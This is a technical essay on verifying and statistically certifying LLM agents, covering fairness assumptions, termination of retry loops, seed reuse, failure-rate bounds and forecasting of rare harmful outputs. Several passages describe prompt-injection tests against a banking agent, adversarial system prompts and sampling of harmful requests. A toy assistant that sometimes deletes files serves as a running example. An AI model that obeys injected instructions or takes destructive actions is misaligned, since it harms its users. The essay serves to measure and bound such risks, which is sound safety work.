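Mistral's zero in Frozen Lake is unimpressive because only four states are reachable and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so Mistral can never reach it. The counts of states and transitions match a player who answers UP in every cell of the top row, which has no holes, and slides back and forth along the edge forever. DeepSeek's zero in the taxi game also needs a qualification. Two of its replies were not valid actions, and the tool replaces invalid replies with a default action, so the result depends on both the model and the parser.

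The probabilities in the table come entirely from the games. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds so that each model always gave the same reply to the same prompt, because the software they used to run the models didn't provide token probabilities. They therefore verified one deterministic policy per model and game, which differs from the policy of a deployed model that samples afresh on every turn.

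Testing several seeds in this way could still miss failures that occur when the model samples each decision afresh. Suppose a player in one cell can wait or move on, and in the next cell can turn left to safety or right into the water. One seed gives "wait" in the first cell and "right" in the second, so the player never leaves the first cell. Another seed gives "move on" and "left", so the player reaches safety. The probability of falling in is zero under both policies. If the model instead samples each decision afresh, with probability 0.5 for each option, the player leaves the first cell with probability 1 and then falls in with probability 0.5.

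When nobody knows a suitable MDP in advance, software can try to learn one. *AgentGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that builds an MDP from an agent's observed behaviour and keeps updating it while checking the probabilities of specified events. The accuracy of the monitor's results depends on how well the learned MDP matches the agent.

### The order of choices

When random draws and unrestricted choices occur in the same system, it matters which comes first. Suppose an opponent tries to guess a fair coin. If the guess comes before the toss, either guess wins with probability 1/2. If the opponent sees the coin before guessing, the opponent always wins. The two calculations use the same numbers in a different order:

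guess first: the maximum over guesses of the average over tosses = 1/2

toss first: the average over tosses of the maximum over guesses = 1

An opponent who guesses after the coin toss can always do at least as well as one who guesses before it, because they can ignore the result. For an AI agent, the opponent might be the author of a web page that the agent will read. The author is guessing before the toss if they finish the page before the agent starts, and after it if their server receives the agent's request and can tailor the page to what the model has just written.

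A verifier who assumes that the opponent chooses late gets a safe bound, but it may be very pessimistic. Assuming an early choice gives a better bound, but it is wrong if the opponent can see the draw. The usual definition of an MDP implicitly assumes a late choice, because a policy can depend on the whole current state. If the program tosses a coin and stores the result in a variable the opponent can't read, that variable is still part of the state, so the model checker will report that the opponent always wins. To get 1/2, the verifier has to use a more complicated model that limits policies to what the opponent can observe.

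None of this affects a safety property that holds for every choice. The dispatcher blocks an undeclared request whether the attacker wrote the malicious page before the model's random draws or after seeing all of them.

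## Fairness assumptions for retries and termination

When choice is unrestricted, a verifier can't prove that the assistant ever stops, because the assistant could choose RETRY on every turn. Such a run has probability zero under the assistant's actual probabilities. A fairness assumption lets the verifier exclude it without knowing those probabilities.

### Weak and strong fairness

Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, introduced several such assumptions for programs whose parts run side by side. Two of them are now standard:

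- **Weak fairness**, or justice: if an option is available at every step from some point on, the run takes it infinitely often.
- **Strong fairness**: if an option is available at infinitely many steps, the run takes it infinitely often.

In temporal logic, strong fairness requires the following of every option a:

G F available(a) → G F taken(a)

G F ("always eventually") means "infinitely often". In the assistant's only infinite run, ANSWER is available on every turn, but the assistant never takes it. This run violates both conditions, so every fair run ends.

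Weak and strong fairness can have different effects when an option is available only some of the time. Suppose the assistant must search the web after each RETRY and can choose among its three actions only after the search ends. ANSWER is then available every other step. Endless retrying satisfies weak fairness, because ANSWER is never continuously available, but it violates strong fairness.

Neither condition excludes any finite run, so a run that deletes files on its first turn is fair. Assuming fairness therefore doesn't help prove safety properties such as "never DELETE".

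Sampling justifies the fairness assumption for an option that has probability at least some fixed ε > 0 whenever it is available, whatever has happened before. After any given turn, the chance of not taking the option the next n times it is available is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. Since this holds after every turn, an option that keeps becoming available is almost surely taken infinitely often, so unfair runs have total probability zero. For ANSWER, ε is 0.6, but the argument would also work with 0.0006.

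### Why exact probabilities don't matter in a finite chain

*Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1983) studies random processes that share a finite set of states, with a schedule that decides which process moves next. It gives conditions for the system to reach a goal almost surely under every fair schedule. These conditions depend only on which transitions are possible.

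To see why, consider a single Markov chain with finitely many states, and suppose that every state the run can reach has a path to the goal. Choose one such path from each of these states, let m be the length of the longest, and let ε > 0 be the probability of the least likely. From any state, the run misses the goal over the next m steps with probability at most 1 − ε. It therefore misses the goal over km steps with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. Conversely, if the run can enter a state with no path to the goal, it has a positive probability of doing so and never reaching the goal. A program can therefore check whether the run reaches the goal with probability one by searching only the graph of possible transitions.

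Suppose the assistant's probabilities change to 0.001 for ANSWER, 0.998 for RETRY and 0.001 for DELETE. The graph is the same, so the run still ends almost surely. But it now takes 500 turns on average instead of 1.7, and it ends in ANSWER half the time instead of 600 times in 601. While the graph stays the same, the exact transition probabilities don't affect whether an event has probability one, but they do affect how long the event takes and the value of any probability strictly between zero and one.

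A decoder can remove transitions from the graph as well as change their probabilities. With top-p sampling at p = 0.99, the modified assistant would keep only RETRY, because its probability of 0.998 already exceeds p. Without the other two transitions, the assistant would retry forever.

Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent Finite-State Programs* (1985) uses a kind of Markov decision process in which a scheduler makes the nondeterministic choices. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis restate this model in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* and call a program correct if it meets its specification with probability one under every scheduler, including those that use the whole history. For example, a scheduler might divide a computer's time between the assistant and a logging program. If it always runs the logging program, the assistant never finishes, but under any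 fair scheduler the assistant gets infinitely many turns and almost surely finishes.

The scheduler also makes checking harder. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis show that without a scheduler, checking time grows linearly with program size and exponentially with the length of the temporal-logic specification. With one, it grows doubly exponentially with that length.

### Fair sequences that don't look random

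Strong fairness captures only part of how random draws behave. The sequence heads, tails, heads, tails and so on forever is strongly fair, because both sides are always available and both come up infinitely often, but it never contains two heads in a row. With independent tosses of a fair coin, each pair of tosses gives two heads with probability 1/4. The chance of avoiding this in n non-overlapping pairs is (3/4)ⁿ, which goes to 0 as n grows, so two heads in a row almost surely turn up.

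A program that releases software only after a randomised test passes twice in a row will almost surely release it eventually, but a verifier who assumes only that "pass" and "fail" each occur infinitely often can't prove this.

Extreme fairness, which Pnueli proposed, requires that for any property of the program's state, if the program makes a random choice infinitely often in states with that property, each outcome occurs infinitely often in those states. If the program stores the last result, a sequence that alternates between "pass" and "fail" is not extremely fair. The program draws infinitely often in states where the last result was "pass", and every one of those draws gives "fail".

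If the program doesn't store the last result, no property of its state picks out those draws, and the alternating sequence counts as extremely fair. Alpha-fairness (α-fairness) excludes the alternating sequence by also allowing properties of the history, such as "the previous toss was heads", if a temporal formula can express them. There are countably many such formulas, and random draws violate the condition for each one with probability zero, so almost every run is α-fair. For a finite-state program, a property in linear temporal logic holds with probability one exactly when every α-fair run satisfies it. *Probabilistic verification* (Pnueli and Zuck, 1993) gives a procedure for a restricted temporal logic that decides whether a finite-state program meets a specification with probability one.

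Even α-fairness doesn't determine frequencies. A sequence can contain every finite pattern of heads and tails infinitely often and still have heads on only one toss in a million, so α-fairness can support "two heads in a row eventually occur" but not "about half the tosses are heads".

Lengál, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems*, point out that ordinary fairness sets no limit on how long a scheduler may delay a process. It could delay the assistant for one step, then ten, then a hundred. They use a stronger condition, finitary fairness, from Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary fairness* (1998), which requires every delay to stay within some fixed but unknown limit k. With this condition, their tool proved termination for Herman's protocol, by which a network recovers from a faulty state, and for some models from biology, although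 these systems are not guaranteed to terminate under ordinary fairness.

Finitary fairness is a reasonable assumption for a queue of requests but wrong for a model's random draws. If someone tosses a coin forever, then for any fixed k they will almost surely get a run of more than k tails.

### Attempts that can always succeed but may never do so

The finite-chain argument relied on a single ε that works for every state. If each attempt starts from a new state, its probability of success can be positive every time and still fall too quickly. Suppose that attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n+1)², so the first attempts succeed with probabilities 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The chance that the first N attempts all fail is

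(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(N+1)²) = (N+2) / (2(N+1))

The product simplifies because 1 − 1/(n+1)² equals n(n+2)/(n+1)², so nearly all the factors cancel. After ten attempts, 54.5% of runs have not succeeded, and after a hundred, 50.5% have not. The limit is one half, so half of all runs never succeed.

All of those runs are unfair, because success was possible on every attempt and never happened. A verifier who assumed fairness would conclude by valid reasoning that all runs end, but the assumption would be false half the time.

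If attempt n instead succeeds with probability 1/(n+1), the chance of N failures in a row is 1/(N+1), which tends to zero. The run then succeeds almost surely, but the expected number of attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) distinguishes almost-sure termination from the stronger requirement that the expected running time be finite. Its example of a program that terminates almost surely but has infinite expected running time is a symmetric random walk, which moves one step left or right with equal probability until it reaches zero.

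A fixed minimum probability for each transition is not enough either if there are infinitely many states. Suppose a repair loop starts with one bug. Each attempt removes a bug with probability 0.4 and adds another with probability 0.6. The chance x of ever getting from one bug to none satisfies

x = 0.4 + 0.6x²

The solutions are 2/3 and 1, and the smaller is the actual probability of termination, so a third of runs never finish. Every state has a path to zero bugs, but the path gets longer and less likely as bugs accumulate. Chatterjee, Novotný and Žikelić (2016), in *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination*, describe a similar random walk that usually drifts towards termination but drifts away from it after crossing 100. Starting at 10, the walk crosses 100 with probability below 10⁻⁵, so it terminates with very high probability but not almost surely.

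For programs with infinitely many states, *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) uses two functions of the state, along with conditions that link them. One function shows that the program can always reach termination. The other must not increase on average, which prevents the run from drifting away from termination. If each repair attempt either removed or added one bug, each with probability 0.5, the number of bugs could serve as both functions, and the loop would end with probability 1. If the probability of removing a bug were 0.4 and that of adding one were 0.6, the number of bugs would rise by 0.2 per attempt on average, so this proof would fail.

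A conversation with a language model can resemble any of these cases. Many agents add each failed attempt and its error message to the context before trying again, as the code-writing loop in *The LLMbda Calculus* does. The message may help the model, or the accumulated failures may lead it to repeat them. Either way, each attempt starts from a different context, so the success rate on the first attempt doesn't give a lower bound for the hundredth.

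A real context window is finite, so if the software discards old messages when the window is full, there are finitely many possible contexts and the finite-chain theorem may apply again. Without truncation of the token probabilities, softmax gives every reply within the length limit a positive probability, so the loop almost surely succeeds if some acceptable reply always fits. But the smallest probability of an acceptable reply over all those contexts might be 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which would make the theorem useless in practice. With top-k or top-p truncation, an acceptable reply may have probability zero in some contexts, and then the theorem may not apply.

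### The 4/δ bound for repair loops

In a repair loop, a model writes code, a verifier rejects it and reports an error, and the model tries again. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) claims to prove that such loops almost surely end with verified code. It divides the work into four stages: writing the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (conditions that stay true on every pass through a loop) and proving the result with an automated solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ. The loop moves to the next stage after a success and repeats the same stage after a failure.

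Under these assumptions, each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so all four take 4/δ, or eight attempts when δ = 0.5. The proof of almost-sure success is also correct, because the chain has five states and the last can be reached from each of the others.

The theorem is stated for a constant δ, but it is enough that every attempt succeeds with probability at least δ > 0, whatever has happened before. The average is then at most 4/δ. A positive probability without a common lower bound would not be enough, as success probabilities of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on show. Dantas and colleagues list a changing δ among the threats to their results and give a filling context window as one possible cause.

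The experiments by Dantas and colleagues can't show whether real loops meet the assumption. They report 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9, all of which reached the verified state. In each trial, the software added four random draws from the geometric distribution, which gives the number of attempts until the first success when each attempt succeeds with probability δ. The trials used no language model or verifier, and all 90,000 took about a tenth of a second of processor time. The averages agree with 4/δ because the simulation has the theorem's assumptions built in. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that tests with real models are future work, but they write in the abstract that the bound "accurately mirrors system behavior".

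They take typical values of δ from published success rates, which range from 0.36 to 0.88. One is 0.479, the share of theorems that the Baldur system proved in a single attempt. A success rate across many tasks is not a lower bound for each task. Baldur's rate could mean that every theorem has a 47.9% chance per attempt, or that Baldur always proves 47.9% of the theorems and never proves the rest. In the second case, more than half of the loops would run forever. Loops can also be slow when every task is possible. If half the tasks succeed with probability 0.9 per attempt and half with 0.02, the average rate is 0.46, which suggests about two attempts per stage. The actual average is about 26, because the hard tasks need 50 attempts each on average.

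The chain also never returns to an earlier stage, although proofs often fail because the code is wrong. If every failure sent the work back to the first stage, the loop would need four successes in a row. It would still finish almost surely, but the average number of attempts would rise from 8 to 30 at δ = 0.5, and from 13 to 175 at δ = 0.3. Real loops probably fall between these extremes.

One of the theorem's formulas is wrong even under its own assumptions. Dantas and colleagues bound the chance of needing more than k attempts by α(1 − δ)ᵏ, where α is a constant that depends on δ. For δ = 0.5, α is at most 8 under the usual ways of measuring the size of a matrix, so the bound for k = 16 is at most 0.012%. The true figure is 1.06%, and the paper's own simulations agree with it, since 1% of trials took 17 attempts or more. The correct expression adds up the chances of at most three successes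 in k attempts:

P(more than k attempts) = Σⱼ₌₀³ C(k, j) δʲ (1 − δ)ᵏ⁻ʲ

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j attempts succeed. This sum also shrinks quickly, but a time limit set from the published formula would be exceeded nearly ninety times as often as expected.

Reaching the verified state is only as valuable as the verifier and the specification. Suppose the final check is a second language model that accepts each faulty program with probability 1/100, independently of earlier checks. Then even a loop whose model never writes a correct program will almost surely end, after 100 attempts on average, with a faulty program marked as verified.

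### Retrying with the same seed

So far, every attempt has drawn new random numbers. A program can instead reset the generator to the same seed at every retry, as the first section mentioned. Because RETRY also restores the original context, the draw u on the first turn then determines the whole run.

Any u from 0.6 up to 0.999 leads to endless retries, and any other u ends the run on its first turn.

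| Outcome | New draw each turn | Same seed and context each turn |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in ANSWER | 99.834% | 60% |
| Ends in DELETE | 0.166% | 0.1% |
| Never ends | 0% | 39.9% |

A tester who starts the program with many seeds and records only the first call will find ANSWER, RETRY and DELETE in the right proportions. The fault appears only when the tester compares successive calls. If the first call returns RETRY, the second should return RETRY 39.9% of the time, but it always does. Deletions also become rarer, so a test that counted only deletions would show an improvement.

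The finite-chain theorem still holds for this program, but each state must include the generator's seed, because the next action depends on the seed as well as the context. Each seed that leads to RETRY then has its own state, whose only transition is back to itself. A verifier who left the seed out would draw the graph of the original assistant and wrongly conclude that the run ends.

Greedy decoding can cause the same failure without any seed. If RETRY is the most likely action and the context never changes, a greedy decoder picks it on every turn. A provider that reuses stored replies for identical requests would cause the same endless retries.

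### Repairing the loop

The simplest repair is to seed the generator once, at the start of the run, and let it advance across attempts. If developers need to replay individual attempts, they can compute a separate seed for each one from the run's seed and the attempt number. Provided the generator produces effectively independent sequences from these seeds, the chance of an endless run returns to zero. Neither method helps if the probability of success falls too quickly, or if the decoder gives success zero probability.

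If each retry reuses the seed but adds the error message to the prompt, the token probabilities change, so the same u can select a different action. For u = 0.71, the assistant answers as soon as the probability of ANSWER rises above 0.71. But if that probability never rises above 0.9, and DELETE keeps the top 0.001 of the interval, any u between 0.9 and 0.999 leads to endless retries. At least 9.9% of runs would then never end, and more if the probability of ANSWER peaks below 0.9.

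A program can also change the context by clearing it. Dantas and colleagues suggest resetting the context or raising the temperature if the recent success rate falls below 0.3. They didn't test this, but resets can help in some cases. If attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n+1)² because failures accumulate in the context, resetting after every failure keeps the probability at 1/4. The loop then succeeds almost surely, after four attempts on average. Resetting also discards error messages that might have been useful, and it doesn't help if the model can't solve the task from the original context.

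If each call returns, a loop limited to N attempts stops in every possible run, and proving this requires no assumptions about fairness or probability. But some runs stop without success, and their share depends on how the attempts are related. The table shows this share.

| How attempts behave | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with new draws | 1.0% | 0.01% | about 10⁻³⁸% |
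| Attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n+1) | 16.7% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Attempt n succeeds with probability 1/(n+1)² | 58.3% | 54.5% | 50.5% |
| Assistant with same seed and context | 39.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |

If every attempt ends the loop with probability at least δ, whatever happened before, the chance of reaching a limit of N attempts without ending is at most (1 − δ)ᴺ. To keep this bound at or below a target η, N must be at least log η / log(1 − δ). The assistant ends the loop on each turn with probability 0.601, so a target of one in a million requires 16 turns. If the true probability were 0.3, about 1 run in 300 would still be retrying after 16 turns. The program must report such a run as a failure, because returning the last rejected attempt would defeat the purpose of the check.

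## Estimating probabilities from repeated runs

A customer who sees only the assistant's outputs can't read its probabilities, but can run it many times and count the deletions. A single deletion refutes the claim that no run ever deletes files, but no number of clean runs can prove it, because DELETE might be too improbable to show up. Clean runs can support the weaker claim that the probability of deletion is below some bound, with a known risk of error.

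### Bounds from a thousand runs

Suppose a tester runs the assistant n times, independently and under the same conditions, and x of the runs end in DELETE. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound on the true rate p. With confidence 1 − α,

p ≤ x/n + √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For 1,000 runs and α = 0.05, the second term is 0.0387, so even a test with no failures cannot rule out failure rates up to 3.87%. The inequality also covers averages of scores between 0 and 1, such as those of a toxicity classifier, but this generality makes it loose for rare failures.

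The Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact distribution of a pass-or-fail count. It is the value of p that solves

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α

At this rate, x or fewer failures would occur with probability exactly α. If no run fails, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so 1,000 runs give p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version for many answers to one fixed prompt. It splits the permitted error between a lower and an upper bound, and at 95% confidence it would give an upper bound of 0.368% for the same 1,000 runs.

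The assistant's true rate is 1/601, or 0.166%. The table shows what a test of 1,000 runs would report.

| Deletions | Probability of this count | Clopper-Pearson upper bound | Hoeffding upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9% | 0.299% | 3.87% |
| 1 | 31.5% | 0.47% | 3.97% |
| 2 | 26.2% | 0.63% | 4.07% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 0.77% | 4.17% |

About one test in five therefore records no deletions, although the assistant does delete files. To certify a deletion rate below 0.1%, a tester needs 2,995 runs without a deletion using the Clopper-Pearson bound, or about 1.5 million using Hoeffding's. The assistant's deletion rate is not below 0.1%, and it would pass the 2,995-run test with probability 0.7%.

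Even a true claim can be hard to certify. The assistant's deletion rate is below 0.2%, and 1,497 consecutive runs without a deletion would certify that, but the assistant achieves this only 8% of the time. A test that allows some deletions and has an 80% chance of certifying the claim needs roughly 100,000 runs.

The choice of bound also affects how many results can be certified in practice. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) applied three bounds to the same combinations of model, task and target error rate, with a 10% allowance for wrong certificates. Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations; Bernstein's, which accounts for variance, certified 72; and a tighter method certified 80.

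### What "95% confidence" refers to

The 95% describes the testing procedure. Whatever the true rate is, at least 95% of tests run this way produce a bound above it. The calculation does not give the probability that the assistant's rate is below 0.299%. Calculating that probability would require a prior assumption about which rates are plausible.

The difference matters when people see only the certificates that testers issue. Suppose a company tests 100 assistants, all with deletion rates just above 0.1%, using the test with 2,995 runs. About five pass by chance, and all five certificates are wrong, even though the test works as designed. If most of the assistants had been much safer, nearly all the certificates would have been correct. With the allowance raised to 20%, the tighter method in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* issued 89 certificates, of which three (3.4%)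 were wrong. That percentage depends on which systems the researchers tested as well as on the method.

### Stopping early

A tester who watches the results come in will want to stop once they look good enough, which can invalidate a claim based on the bounds above. Suppose the tester starts again from zero after every deletion and reports only the first unbroken series of 2,995 clean runs. For the assistant, each series succeeds with probability 0.7%, so the tester will almost surely get the false certificate eventually. Even without restarts, the result depends on when the tester stops, because the interval changes unevenly as results arrive. When Nazeri and colleagues plotted the interval for one prompt at temperature 1, it jumped with each of the four harmful answers they found.

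A sequential test allows for this from the start. Let p₀ = 0.001 be the rate to rule out, and choose a smaller rate p₁ before the test. The tester keeps a score M, which starts at 1, and multiplies it after each run:

after a clean run: M × (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

after a deletion: M × p₁/p₀

If the true rate is p₀ or higher, the average value of M is at most 1 after any number of runs. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20. The tester can therefore check M after every run and certify a rate below 0.1% as soon as M reaches 20, with the same 5% risk of error.

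Choosing p₁ = 0 reproduces the simple clean test: M reaches 20 after 2,995 clean runs, and one deletion sets it to zero permanently. With p₁ = 0.0005, a certificate takes 5,987 clean runs, but a deletion only halves M, and about 1,385 more clean runs can reverse that. Under this version, the assistant would have only about a 0.02% chance of getting a false certificate, even if the tester never stopped testing.

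In the reverse test with p₁ = 0.002, each deletion doubles M and each clean run lowers it slightly. If M reaches 20, that is evidence that the assistant's deletion rate exceeds 0.1%. At the assistant's true rate, M takes about 20,000 runs on average to reach 20. A worse assistant would fail sooner, so the tester would not have to commit to a fixed number of runs.

Boundaries that stay valid at every step can be very conservative. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* uses Hoeffding's inequality to build one for a system that releases some outputs and withholds others. With an error limit of 10%, the system released only 388 of the 600 outputs in one stream, and none of those released were wrong. The paper acknowledges that the system withholds too many outputs when errors are rare.

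### Many prompts, or many answers to one prompt

So far the prompt has been fixed, but in use prompts vary, and each prompt x has its own failure probability p(x). A tester who draws prompts at random and takes one answer to each estimates the average of p(x) over the distribution the prompts were drawn from. As with Baldur's success rate in the previous section, the tester can't tell from this average whether every prompt fails occasionally or a few prompts always fail. The tester can distinguish these cases by sampling several answers to each prompt.

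Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sampled 10,000 answers at temperature 1 to each of 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful greedy answer with the share that got at least one harmful sampled answer.

| Model | Greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
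| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A second language model judged the answers, and the "at least one in 10,000" measure is very sensitive to its mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 on average, about 63% of requests would appear in the right-hand column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge wrongly flags answers less often than that, at least for Olmo.

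An estimate for one prompt is also weak evidence about paraphrases of it. When Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, the estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability rose from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.28 under the most harmful of the 25 wordings.

Statistical certification addresses this variation by sampling prompts from a stated distribution and reporting a confidence interval. According to Wadhwa and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues developed such certificates for bias and for knowledge comprehension in 2024, and later work covers multi-turn conversations and agents' choice of tools. The BEAVER paper adds a version that treats randomness in the prompts and in the answers separately. It computes bounds for each prompt without sampling answers, so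 the only statistical uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

Each prompt pairs a base request with an adversarial system prompt, and every pair is equally likely. There are 50 base requests per task, or 32 for insecure code, with 100 to 200 system prompts for each. The team drew 300 pairs per task, counted those that BEAVER certified as risky, meaning a violation probability above 10%, and computed a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval.

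| Task | Lower end of the interval for the share of risky prompts |
|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | at least 42% for each of the five models |
| Insecure code | at least 27% for each model, and 46% for Llama-3.3-70B |
| Toxic text | 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, 83% to 90% for the other three |

Raising the confidence to 99% lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points.

BEAVER counts undecided prompts as not risky, so the lower ends of the intervals are sound, but the true share of risky prompts could be above the upper ends. On toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 of Qwen3-4B's 300 prompts as risky and left 104 undecided. Counting all the undecided prompts as risky would raise the upper end to about 58%, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 58%.

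The intervals also apply only to the distribution the team sampled. For insecure code, they cover new pairings of the same 32 requests with the listed system prompts, but not any other request.

### Forecasting outputs that no test has produced

A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as its testers tried. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from a small test to the worst prompt in a large deployment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Their method starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test answer shows the behaviour, some prompts are more likely to produce it than others.

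1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, estimate S(ψ), the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, which is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

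On this line, the exponent of the probability shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk to 5/6 of its size, so the forecast for the worst prompt in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·¹⁷, and for the worst in 100,000 it is 10⁻³·⁴⁷, or about 0.03%.

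Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

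Most of these experiments used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one specific harmful sentence. A customer who sees only outputs would have to estimate each elicitation probability by sampling. Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 10,000 prompts per substance and 100 to 500 answers per prompt. Their average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but sampling can't estimate the very small probabilities that cause the largest errors in the other experiments.

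The forecast depends on two assumptions, which *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states explicitly. The line must remain nearly straight when extended to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be worst. The second assumption can fail even if the test prompts are a fair sample. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model comply with a forbidden request. A test of a million prompts has a 1% chance of including one, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would include about a hundred.

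Schwarzer and Niekum also separate random error from error caused by the shape of the tail. With ten fitted scores, random error raises forecasts on average, which is consistent with the low share of underestimates that Jones and colleagues found. Missing a rare kind of prompt in the test lowers forecasts, and this effect can be larger. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast risk of an answer beginning with an offensive word was too low for all eleven models tested. In an example Schwarzer and Niekum chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

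Their remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits it. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small elicitation probabilities with fewer samples. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered assistant in the running example deletes with probability 0.1 per turn, retries with probability 0.399 and answers otherwise. Each run that ends in DELETE then has weight 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. About 16.6% of runs end in DELETE, and 0.01 × 0.166 gives the original rate of 0.166%. With 1,000 runs, the typical error of this estimate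 is 0.012 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for direct counting.

On real models, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting, but it requires access to the weights. The comparison omitted requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 × 10⁻¹². Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, and the forecasts matched well. But they split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both halves, and the experiment mainly tested new wordings of familiar requests.

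### Repeats of the same case

All the bounds above assume independent runs. Benchmarks often break this assumption by running each case several times and counting every run. Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in their LLMbda language on simulated banking tasks, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. In 47 combinations of task and attack, the agent's plan could plausibly have let the attack succeed. They ran each of these combinations three times per model, and with two of the three models the agent resisted the attack in all 141 runs.

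The Wilson interval is another standard interval for proportions. When all n independent trials succeed, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is n/(n + 3.84). With n = 141 this would be 97.3%, but Garby and colleagues used the 47 combinations as n, which gives 92.4%.

Their results with a third model, GPT-5.2, support the cautious count. It failed in two of 141 runs, both on the same combination, in which a file the agent was supposed to follow contained a malicious payment request. If the runs had been independent, the probability of both failures being on the same combination would have been 2/140, or 1.4%.

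Statisticians describe the overlap between repeats with a correlation ρ. For k repeats of each of c cases, the effective number of independent runs is

ck / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The effective number of runs is 141 when ρ = 0 and 47 when ρ = 1. A standard estimate from the GPT-5.2 results gives ρ = 0.5 and about 70 effective runs, but this estimate depends on a single failing case. A perfect score gives no information about ρ because the results don't vary.

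Even 47 may be too many, because the combinations come from 16 tasks and nine attacks. Many of them share a task or an attack, and a weakness in one task could cause several failures. The interval also doesn't give the success rate of a real attacker who looks for the weakest point, because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and attacks.

### A coin tossed once per session

Repeated runs can also share a hidden condition. Suppose one service tosses a fair coin on every call and reports the result, while another tosses it once at the start of each session and reports that result on every call. Across many sessions, both report heads half the time, so we can distinguish them only by comparing successive calls within a session, as with the reused seed in the previous section.

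| Pattern within a session | New toss on each call | One toss per session |
|---|---|---|
| Two calls agree | 50% | 100% |
| Ten calls all agree | 0.2% | 100% |
| Typical error of the share of heads, 10 sessions of 100 calls | 1.6 points | 15.8 points |

A safety bound can be worthless if all the runs come from one session. Suppose a fault affects 5% of sessions and makes the assistant delete files on every run in them. A tester who does all 1,000 runs in one session will see no deletions 95% of the time, and will then calculate a 95% upper bound of 0.299% on the deletion rate. The true rate across sessions is 5%, so a bound that should be too low at most 5% of the time is too low 95% of the time. One run in each of 1,000 sessions would almost certainly reveal the fault.

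A tester can detect session-level state by opening many sessions, sending the same prompt at least twice in each, and comparing agreement within sessions with agreement between them. Eight sessions with two calls each are enough for the coin, because if the service tosses on every call, all eight pairs agree with probability only 1/256. The second call must not include the first reply in its context, because a model that can read its earlier answer may repeat it without any hidden state. Making more than two calls per session helps detect other patterns, such as alternation between heads and tails after a random start.

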